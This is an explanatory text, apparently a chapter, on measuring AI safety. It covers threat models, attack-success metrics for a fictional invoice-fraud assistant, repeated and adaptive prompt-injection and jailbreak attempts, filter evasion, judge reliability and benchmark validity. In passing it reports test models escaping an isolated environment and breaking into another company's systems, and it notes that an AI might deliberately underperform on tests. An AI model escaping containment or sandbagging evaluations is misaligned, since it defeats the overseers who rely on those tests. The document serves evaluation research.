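The metric is the share of 20-attempt campaigns in which the assistant orders a fraudulent payment. A payment counts as fraudulent if it breaks the firm's rule about real suppliers and real orders. The unit is the campaign because the firm's loss estimate counts campaigns, and a fraudster with 20 tries will succeed more often than one with a single try. The attempts must cover the three tricks in the attack tree: hidden instructions, plausible invoices for work that nobody ordered, and false notices of changed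 bank details. A false notice pays off only when the real supplier's next invoice arrives, so testers must send that invoice before they record the attempt as failed.

The threshold follows from the loss the director will tolerate. The threat model puts the expected loss at $200,000 a year if every campaign leads to a payment order, so if only a share q of them does,

expected annual loss = $200,000 × q.

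Setting this equal to the tolerated $25,000 gives

q = 25,000 / (50 × 0.2 × 20,000) = 0.125, or 12.5% of campaigns.

This threshold has the three properties. Testers can count payment orders in a log, the formula connects the count to the loss, and anyone who accepts the definition of a fraudulent payment will read the log the same way. The threshold also depends on the threat model's assumptions. If the bank stops only 60% of fraudulent payments, it falls to 6.25%. Because a rate of 12.5% uses up the whole tolerance, a cautious director might demand a lower one. The director has to set the threshold before the test.

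### Starting from a convenient benchmark

Suppose the firm had instead started with a public benchmark of 500 emails containing hidden instructions, and the assistant had obeyed the instructions in 2% of the emails. Someone then writes in the threat model that outsiders may hide instructions in emails and that a rate of up to 5% is acceptable. The record now contains a threat, a metric and a threshold that appear to be linked.

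Several details would reveal this. The threat description covers only what the benchmark contains, so the record omits changed bank details and invoices for things the firm never ordered. The metric counts single emails, although the fraudster gets 20 tries. Nobody can derive the 5% threshold from a tolerated loss, and the result is well below it. The dates may also help, if the first version of the threat model is later than the test. The most useful check is to ask which result would have led the firm to keep human confirmation, and why that one.

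A similar mismatch occurs in published work. Several groups have tested models' cybersecurity skills on exercises from CSAW, a long-running student hacking competition. Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these exercises have little to do with security. One involves finding a path through a maze, and another involves finding a route through a tree of data. A model's score on them could rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Specifying the adversary's bottleneck in the threat model would have ruled these exercises out.

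Evaluators can still use convenient data and benchmarks. Basili and colleagues recommend using existing data where it is available and reliable, but only once the questions are settled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also expects evaluators to use public benchmarks. It says they should first specify what they are evaluating for, then document what each candidate benchmark measures and how that relates to the objective. Where a benchmark measures something related to the objective but not the objective itself, they should use threat models and expert knowledge to build evidence for the connection. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also warns that a decision to automate scoring favours what a machine can easily score over the property evaluators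 want to measure.

As a safeguard, evaluators can preregister a test by documenting their questions, scoring and planned analysis before they begin. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends preregistration only with reservations, because evaluators often discover a new test's flaws while running it. They would keep most of the benefit if they recorded each change with its date and reason. For example, the firm could fix a broken test email halfway through without giving up its 12.5%.

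### How much of the attack to test

The firm can run the whole attack against its assistant, using a dummy bank account. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't do that with a biological weapon, so they have to choose how much of the threat to reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment, which it says developers may combine or run in parallel.

| Assessment | What it can show | Inference it needs | Time and cost |
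|---|---|---|---|
| Relative: compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged acceptable | The new model is less capable than one that is safe without safeguards, or similar to one whose safeguards it will share | The benchmarks track dangerous ability, and the earlier judgement was right | Days, mostly automated |
| Bottleneck: test for a specific ability that experts think an adversary lacks | The model would leave that obstacle in place | The obstacle is real, the test represents it, and the adversary has no way round it | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer if findings need follow-up |
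| Threat simulation: have people or the model carry out a substantial part of the attack in safe form | Whether the model makes the attack more likely to succeed, and by how much | The participants, materials and conditions resemble the real ones | "Extremely resource intensive", and not feasible for every model |

A relative assessment works best for a model that is clearly behind others. Near a threshold, the comparison becomes unreliable because a small improvement on a benchmark could reflect an important gain. Bottleneck assessments can go wrong when experts identify the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats might still help with other steps. An adversary could also combine two models that each fail a different part of the test.

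Threat simulations need the fewest assumptions about which step matters, but they are still imperfect. For example, a laboratory study gives participants equipment and materials that a real attacker would struggle to get. A realistic simulation can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

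Results from biology show how much the choice of metric can matter. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task in a real laboratory. The trial may have missed a modest effect, and newer models might do better. But anyone who treated planning as the only bottleneck would have overestimated what the mid-2025 models let a novice do.

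### Capability levels and distance to harm

Bottleneck tests and simulations both produce many separate results, which evaluators have to turn into a judgement. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), describes a way to do this. Evaluators group the tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and plot the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero as the tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

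The highest task level a model is judged able to handle depends on the success rate required. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and 1% at level 5. With a cut-off of 10%, it can handle level 4 tasks, but with a cut-off of 50%, only level 2. The choice of cut-off should be based on the threat model. An adversary who can easily retry may be satisfied with a model that succeeds one time in ten, while one who will be discovered after a single failure needs a much more reliable model.

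Irregular also explains how levels for different capabilities combine. An adversary can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each with its own set of minimum capabilities, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one set. This has the same form as an attack tree. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails tailored to their victims is irrelevant to the threat of an AI agent attacking large corporate networks on its own. The risk is very different if the model also has basic skill in lateral movement and in exploiting software flaws.

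Irregular leaves the question of what level should count as dangerous for a given threat to later work. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says its report gives no detailed guidance on when capabilities become concerning enough to require action. One approach it describes uses human expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model still performs well below expert level, the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people with less than expert ability pose no unacceptable risk, which may be reasonable for engineering a virus but isn't for sending fraudulent invoices.

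The CSIS article focuses on the adversary's starting point. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate and the adversary's resources to a ladder towards it. A state or a trained expert already has many of the rungs, such as money, materials or skill, and an AI model may add some of the missing ones. The model's contribution is how much closer it brings that particular adversary to the gate. The same laboratory advice might therefore help someone with a working laboratory far more than a novice without materials.

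On this account, an evaluation should identify the harmful outcome, the adversary and their existing resources, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. It should also state the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill, the obstacles that remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. The "distance" is a metaphor and has no unit, but it leads to a practical recommendation to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without the model, where the difference for each group is the uplift. The difficulty of reaching an outcome does not indicate its severity.

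### What a failed test can show

All of these methods can lead to the conclusion that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that no test can establish this. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability, but when a model fails, the tester may have used it badly. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. When other researchers gave it new scaffolding (software that organises its work and connects it to tools), it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

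Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what an argument from failed tests would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They present an inability argument, which holds that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. They start with the easiest relevant attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. One such attack is a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.

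Nobody can test the real ability directly, so evaluators choose proxy tasks, which are practical exercises whose results should predict it. To set the threshold, they measure how non-experts and apprentices score on the tasks using only internet search. If non-experts with the model still score below the apprentices, the evaluators may claim that the model doesn't raise non-experts to apprentice level.

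The claim holds only if the tasks and the threshold are adequate and the evaluators drew out, or elicited, the model's abilities "to the fullest extent required by the risk model". Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated adversary. If the adversary is sophisticated, evaluators should improve the prompts, tools and scaffolding and train the model further on relevant examples, until more effort brings little improvement. Someone independent should also review the choice of tasks, because a developer eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly.

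Barnett and Thiergart concede part of this when the danger is misuse by people. Only the abilities that those people could draw out matter then, so evaluators who are better at elicitation than the attackers can in principle assess the risk. They consider this feasible against amateurs, much harder against states, and doubtful once attackers have their own copy of the model. They also think that current evaluations fall short of this standard. They don't make the same concession when an AI system is itself the adversary, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found, or deliberately do badly on the test.

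The disagreement over human misuse is therefore mainly about whether evaluators can know they have done enough. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds as a margin for techniques that evaluators missed. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests the margin may have to be very large, because better scaffolding multiplied the success rate by about 14 even without repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people often find better techniques soon after a model's release, so developers may want to give a negative result an expiry date.

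The same limit applies to the invoice assistant. A result below 12.5% supports unattended payment only if fraudsters are no better at deceiving the assistant than the testers were.

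## Matching the test to the attacker's access and number of attempts

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the assumed attacker, so one model can have many rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model, gives several. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

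### Settings to take from the threat model

Testers have to reproduce the attacker that the threat model describes. The table lists the settings they need, with entries for the fictional invoice fraudster.

| Setting | What the testers need to know | Invented invoice fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What he can read, send or change | Sends mail from outside; can't read the assistant's instructions or use a supplier's mailbox |
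| Knowledge of the defence | Whether he knows which filters and rules protect the system | Knows what vendors and researchers publish |
| Attempts | How many tries he gets | 20 per campaign |
| Time and money | What he can spend on preparation | A few days and an ordinary computer |
| Adaptation | Whether he changes his approach after a failure | Yes, but he sees only whether money arrives |
| Success | Which outcome counts | The assistant orders a payment that breaks the firm's rule |

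The entries for knowledge, time and adaptation are new because the firm's threat model didn't cover them. Nobody noticed the gap until someone had to design the test.

The firm may reject an assistant that is safe enough if testers give the simulated attacker more access than the real one has, or approve one that isn't if they give him less.

Knowledge of the defence can matter even more. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested five published attacks on chat models under one shared threat model, using ten openly available models and 300 harmful requests. Earlier studies had set different limits on computing power and on how natural the text had to look, which made their success rates hard to compare. In the shared threat model, the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. He can inspect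 the model's internals but can't remove the provider's safety instructions, and his message has to pass a filter that rejects unusual text but lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

With the filter on, the success rates of the two strongest attacks fell to about 0%. After the researchers adapted each attack to the filter, the strongest succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter, and the second strongest on 24%, compared with 28%. A team that tested only the original versions would have concluded that the filter stopped both attacks.

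Boreiko and colleagues also conclude that success rates are lower than earlier work had presented, but their support for this is modest. The averages fell by 0 to 7 percentage points compared with the researchers' own reruns of each attack without the filter, not with the rates published by the attack's inventors. The rates themselves are out of date, since the data are from 2024 and the largest models have 13 billion parameters.

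*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt published attack success rates. It retested 11 attack methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Some methods did much worse than in their original reports because the models' replies sounded cooperative but no longer answered the harmful request. Newer models were generally harder to attack. Some small models also had low attack success rates because they couldn't follow a complicated attack, but that protection may disappear when the developer improves the model.

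A fixed list of attacks also becomes less useful as developers catch up with it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so testers could learn little more from those tests. OpenAI responded by training a separate model to find new attacks. NIST sees similar value in public competitions, where people develop new attacks against the specific defences they face. Both approaches simulate an adaptive attacker better than a fixed list does.

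A limit on testers' time or money can make a defence look better than it is. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model to judge whether text is unusual. The strongest attack, once adapted, succeeded on 62% of requests against either filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computing against the second. Testers with little computing power might have stopped before the attack succeeded and reported that the system was robust. That result would hold for an attacker with no more computing power than the testers, so the report has to state the computing limit alongside the success rate.

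### From one attempt to many

The calculation for the fraudster's 100 emails in the opening example works for any number of attempts k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt, 18.2% for 20 and 63.4% for 100.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for each one, but real targets differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose a trick never works on half of all assistants and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts against one randomly chosen assistant have about a 43% chance of at least one success, not the 63% the formula gives, because an attacker who has picked an immune assistant gains nothing by persisting. When targets differ in this way, putting the average rate into the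 formula overstates the risk.

Published figures fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, where the formula predicts 3.0%.

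Adaptation has the opposite effect. If the fraudster learns from each failure, his later attempts are more likely to succeed than his first, so a p measured on first attempts understates the risk of a campaign. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger, so testers have to find out by letting someone use the full attempt budget.

Estimating a separate p for each target can create the opposite error, making predicted risk too low. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, used the formula to predict the result of 1,000 attempts, and compared that with the actual result. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and scoring method, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. They were too low in 11 combinations, and in the twelfth every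 request eventually succeeded, as predicted. The predictions were low because short tests tend to miss rare successes. A request that works on average once in 500 attempts will probably show no success in 100, giving an estimated rate of zero, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 86%.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the measured share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, they predict

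S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a,

where the fitted curve supplies a. For example, if S(100) is 60% and a is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is about 80%. This method reduced the average error from 12 points to 1.7. It still treats attempts on the same request as independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns.

The number of attempts can also change which attack is the most dangerous. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, the attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt was the more likely to succeed within 15 attempts. The invented firm's fraudster has 20 attempts, so testers who chose their attack by its single-attempt rate might choose the wrong one.

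Researchers have made a similar mistake in published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the inventors of the 392-response attack compared its 89% success rate with 31% for an established attack that got only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent ordinary harmful requests 50 times each to an older Llama model and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, though with a different scoring system. Much of the success credited to attack methods may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

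### The invoice test and its margin of error

The invented firm now tests its assistant with 200 attempts, fewer than the 1,000 invoices in the opening example, and two of them lead to a fraudulent payment order. The rate is again 1% per attempt, so the formula gives an 18.2% chance of at least one success in a 20-attempt campaign. That is above the finance director's threshold of 12.5%, but two successes are too few to establish that the true chance is above it.

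A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 2 successes in 200, the exact binomial method gives about 0.12% to 3.6% per attempt. Putting both ends into the formula gives about 2% to 52% per campaign. The assistant could be well within the director's tolerance or exceed it fourfold, which makes any estimate of yearly losses uncertain too.

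The firm could have predicted this, because even with no successes in 200 attempts, the interval would have reached 1.8% per attempt, or 31% per campaign, which is above the threshold. To put the whole interval below the threshold, the firm would have needed about 550 attempts without a success. The 0% that The Decoder cites for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios is uncertain for the same reason. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations users meet, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be as high as 2.8%.

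The firm could also test whole campaigns, letting a tester rewrite the messages after each failure as the fraudster would. It would get only ten campaigns out of 200 attempts. If two of the ten succeeded, the interval would run from about 2.5% to 56%, which is hardly wider than the one from single attempts. This is the better test for a fraudster who adapts, because the result includes the effect of adaptation and the firm doesn't have to assume that attempts within a campaign are independent.

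Both intervals describe only chance variation among attacks like those in the test, so neither accounts for a fraudster more skilled than the testers.

### What counts as an attempt

The public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, includes scores for chemical and biological misuse that give the "chance of a break within one attempt", meaning that the attacker gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. For an attacker with 20 attempts, the formula would turn the two Astra figures into 25% and 45%. These are rough guesses, for the reasons already given. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports that the tracker found safeguards against these kinds of misuse weakening under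 sustained pressure.

The tracker scores prompt injection differently, by the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. On that measure, iAfrica reports 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon's 2.3% and Astra's 2.9% don't indicate similar resistance, because Argon's figure is for 15 attempts and Astra's is for only one.

In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, participants made 5.7 million attempts, counting every message as an attempt, and 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke any model. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, and at a constant 2.8% success rate per message, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Some participants surely sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably also help explain why so many failed. The 2.8% rate therefore doesn't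 describe the typical participant or the successful ones, who averaged 133 breaks each. Evaluators can decide which group to look at if the threat model specifies the adversary's skill.

The same results can look mild or disastrous depending on the unit of measurement. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an earlier Gray Swan competition with one policy violation in every 25 chats and a 100% attack success rate. The 100% presumably means that every target was successfully attacked at least once.

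Buyers can't always get a rate for the number of attempts they care about. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026, Anthropic's gave prompt-injection results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score, and Google's gave no results for prompt injection.

### What counts as a success

An evaluator can check whether an attack on the invoice assistant worked by looking at the log of payment orders. When the attack is meant to produce harmful text, someone has to judge the reply, usually with another language model. Huang and colleagues collected 330 replies to attacks, leaving out plain refusals, and labelled a reply a success if it understood the harmful request and answered it completely. By that standard, 73 attacks (22%) succeeded. They then ran eight existing automated judges on the same replies, and the attack success rate ranged from 0%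 to 92% (305 replies) depending on the judge.

The judges' accuracy against the human labels ranged from 29% to 81%. Accuracy can mislead here, since the judge that counted no successes still scored 78% because most of the attacks had failed. Huang and colleagues' own judge, JailMeter, scored 97% and counted 74 successes. But they wrote the criterion and the labels themselves, and some of the other judges define success differently, such as by whether a reply breaks a company's usage policy. Leaving out refusals also removed the cases on which judges would most easily agree. The spread therefore comes partly from different definitions of success, which a more accurate judge can't resolve.

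The threat model determines whether JailMeter's criterion is appropriate. The criterion suits a novice who needs complete instructions, because half an answer helps him little. An expert who lacks one step may need only a fragment, so the same criterion would count replies that are dangerous in his hands as failed attacks.

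## Checking that a metric measures what it is said to measure

A complete trace link can still be false. Suppose that the invented firm has linked its campaign success rate to the claim about outside fraudsters, but that half of the 200 test invoices arrived in a file format that the assistant can't open. The assistant ordered no payment for those 100 invoices, so the testers counted them as failed attacks. The two successes came from the other 100 attempts, so the rate per attempt is 2% rather than 1%, and the chance of at least one success in a 20-attempt campaign is 33% rather than 18%. The record contains only what the testers meant to measure, so finding this fault requires separate evidence of what they did measure.

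Published tests have had similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence about a measure. Each puts a different question to a safety metric.

| Kind of evidence | Question about the metric | Check on the invented invoice test |
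|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover the whole property, or only the part that is easy to test? | Do the attempts include all three tricks in the attack tree? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other measures of the same property? | Do assistants that do well on this test also do well on another team's invoice-fraud test? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score differ from measures of other properties? | Would an assistant that can't read invoices, or never pays anyone, score just as well? |
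| Criterion validity | Does the score correspond to an outcome outside the test? | Do assistants with low rates order few fraudulent payments in real use? |
| Ecological validity | Do the test conditions resemble the conditions of use? | Do the doctored invoices arrive in a normal mailbox, among normal mail? |
| Reliability | Would a repeat of the test, or another judge, give the same score? | Do two people who read the payment log count the same payments as fraudulent? |

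Content validity is the easiest kind of validity to check against a threat model, because the evaluator can compare what the test covers with what the threat model lists. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. PropensityBench does test self-proliferation, so this last finding applies to the questions analysed, not to all existing tests.

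Criterion validity is the hardest kind of validity to establish for safety, since the outcome is often rare or too harmful to wait for. But the invoice firm could check it by letting the assistant prepare payments for three months while a person still confirms each one, and counting the fraudulent payments that the person stops. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the test is valid, because there may have been few attempts, but finding several would show that the test had missed something.

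Reliability needs a measure that allows for agreement by chance. For two judges who each rate every item, the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The automated judge that found no successful attacks in the comparison by Huang and colleagues had an accuracy of 78%. Because it always gave the same answer, its expected chance agreement with the human labels was also 78%, so κ = (0.78 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.

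Caban recommends a more general statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, when there are more judges or some ratings are missing. He proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when the score is used to decide whether to deploy a system. In his sample of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. He chose the papers to illustrate particular failures as well as good practice, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole field.

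High agreement between judges doesn't make a score valid. Caban gives the example of judges scoring conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. If the simulation is unrealistic, the judges may agree perfectly about behaviour that real customers would never see. In one study he cites, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

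### What surveys of benchmarks found

Few benchmark designers supply much of this evidence. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The omission matters most when differences are small. If a rival assistant obeyed five of 200 doctored invoices and the firm's own obeyed two, chance could easily explain the gap.

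Ulurmak and Kurban also describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models score so alike that the benchmark barely separates them. A saturated test can still reveal that a model has become much worse, but it is weak evidence that one leading model is safer than another.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and coded each on three points: which risks it can detect, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how it connects its measurements to harm in the world. For the risks, they used a matrix from risk management that separates awareness of a risk from understanding of it.

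| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People know of it and understand it | 170 (81%) | Fixed prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards |
| People expect it but don't yet understand it | 33 | Automated searches for new forms of attack |
| Researchers have documented it, but safety testers rarely use the finding | 5 | Worse performance on data unlike the training data |
| Nobody has foreseen it | 2 | Several models interacting, which may reveal herd behaviour |

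Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) explicitly specified the risks they cover. For 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass-or-fail proportion, in which a mild insult can count the same as instructions for a weapon. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those based the levels on earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The others used the designers' judgement or labels from a language model, or gave no reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues also propose weighting refusal rates by how often people make each kind of request, which is a step towards estimating risk.

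The 81% is less damning than it may sound, because a fixed list of known attacks can be a valid measure of resistance to those attacks, and developers need such lists to notice when a new version has become worse. The problem is using the score to support a claim about safety in general. The survey also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports, so its percentages describe what researchers have built rather than what decision makers rely on.

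### Whether tests of the same property agree

Surveys like these rely on what benchmark designers wrote. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead examined the scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They noted what each benchmark was supposed to measure, according to the paper that introduced it, and grouped benchmarks with similar aims into seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal, and four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge.

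Next they ranked the models on every benchmark and used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings from each pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Two tests of refusal should rank the models in a similar order, which would be convergent evidence. Their rankings should also match each other better than either matches the ranking from a test of reasoning, which would be discriminant evidence. Models from one developer's family tend to resemble each other, and the researchers allowed for this when calculating the uncertainty.

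They repeated the comparison with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them in two ways, either assuming that each model has one underlying ability for both benchmarks or assuming that it has a separate ability for each. If assuming separate abilities gives much better predictions, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

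The safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check because tests of the same concept correlated only weakly. The capability benchmarks did poorly on the discriminant check, since a reasoning test often correlated as strongly with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

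BBQ-accuracy, which scores answers to questions designed to reveal social bias, was one of the clearest individual failures. Its ranking of the models was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that it is often the only bias benchmark in the reports that accompany recent commercial models. Readers of these reports may therefore mistake a gain in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

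A weak correlation doesn't show which test is at fault, or whether either is. Two teams may mean different things by "bias" and each measure its own version well. Either way, someone who relies on a score has to read the benchmark's questions to know what it measures, because the name isn't enough. The study covered only single exchanges that a computer could score, so it provides no direct evidence about tests of agents such as the invoice assistant.

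### Safety scores and general capability

Earlier work had also raised the concern that safety scores reflect something other than safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a score for general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

In a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed capability benchmarks with the statistical methods psychologists use to identify human abilities. The "abilities" these methods extracted largely reflected model size. When he accounted for size separately, the ability estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. A strong general factor can therefore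 appear in benchmark results simply because large models do better at most things.

General capability doesn't fully explain the 2026 results for safety benchmarks. If it did, tests of the same safety concept would rank models in nearly the same order, but Desai and colleagues found that they often don't. BBQ-accuracy fits the safetywashing account well, while other safety benchmarks seem to measure several different things, or measure them poorly.

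A correlation with capability isn't always a defect. A more capable assistant may be better at noticing that an instruction in an invoice doesn't come from its employer, and the firm's money is equally safe whatever the reason. The correlation matters if a developer credits the improvement to its safety training, or if a buyer assumes the improvement will continue when capability also helps the attack. Some small models in the tests by Huang and colleagues resisted complicated attacks only because they couldn't follow them. The invented firm can check for this by mixing in genuine invoices that are just as long and awkward. If an assistant mishandles those too, its low fraud rate may be due to incompetence.

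### What a refusal score measures

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the widely used score from HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, measures a single property, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests.

The data came from HELM Safety, a public suite that combines five sets of tests into one score. Its developers don't explicitly say the tests measure refusal, but users might naturally read the scores that way. Four of the five sets could plausibly measure it, but three of those were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, still separated the models enough for analysis. Two language models had judged every reply, and the auditors counted a pass only when both gave full marks. The auditors dropped two prompts, leaving results for 81 models on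 398 prompts.

If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, the models would differ mainly in how strong that tendency was, and the prompts mainly in how hard they were to refuse. A model's results on cybercrime prompts would then largely predict its results on prompts about poisons. If the models have several separate tendencies, a statistical model with several traits should predict the results better than one with a single trait.

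The auditors therefore hid 20% of the results, fitted statistical models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and predicted the hidden part. They repeated this five times and scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gave higher probabilities to the correct results. The last column below converts each log-loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct result.

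| Assumption about the traits | Log-loss | Typical probability for the correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, plus a minimum chance of passing each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, with no labels given in advance | about 0.28 | about 75% |
| Three traits: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

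Statistical models with several traits predicted best, so Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench doesn't isolate a single tendency to refuse. That conclusion is convincing. A hundred of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, and it would be surprising if the language models more willing to reproduce song lyrics were also consistently more willing to explain a poison. But the size of the advantage from adding traits depends on which statistical models are compared. Allowing for a minimum chance of passing closes about two-thirds of the gap between the simplest model and the best one without adding a trait. Many of the 81 language models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than 81 independent ones would.

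The auditors also checked whether a model's developer made a difference. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability and found a handful of prompts on which the two groups still scored differently. Most of these differences disappeared when the auditors matched models on narrower scores, such as refusal of one kind of harm, so the original differences may have come from combining unlike prompts. The auditors don't rule out real differences between the developers.

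Of the 398 prompts, 56 concern chemical or biological harm and 100 concern copyright. A model that fails only the 56 chemical and biological prompts would score 86%, and so would a model that fails only 56 of the copyright prompts. Someone whose threat model concerns poisoning would approve the wrong model half the time if he chose between them by that score. For his trace link, he should use the 56 relevant prompts, accept the wider margin of error, and then check whether those prompts cover the kind of help his adversary needs.

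### Comparing scores with work in a laboratory

A test can have excellent content and consistent scoring and still fail to predict what people do with a model. Hong and colleagues published a rare check of this in February 2026, the randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. Of the participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

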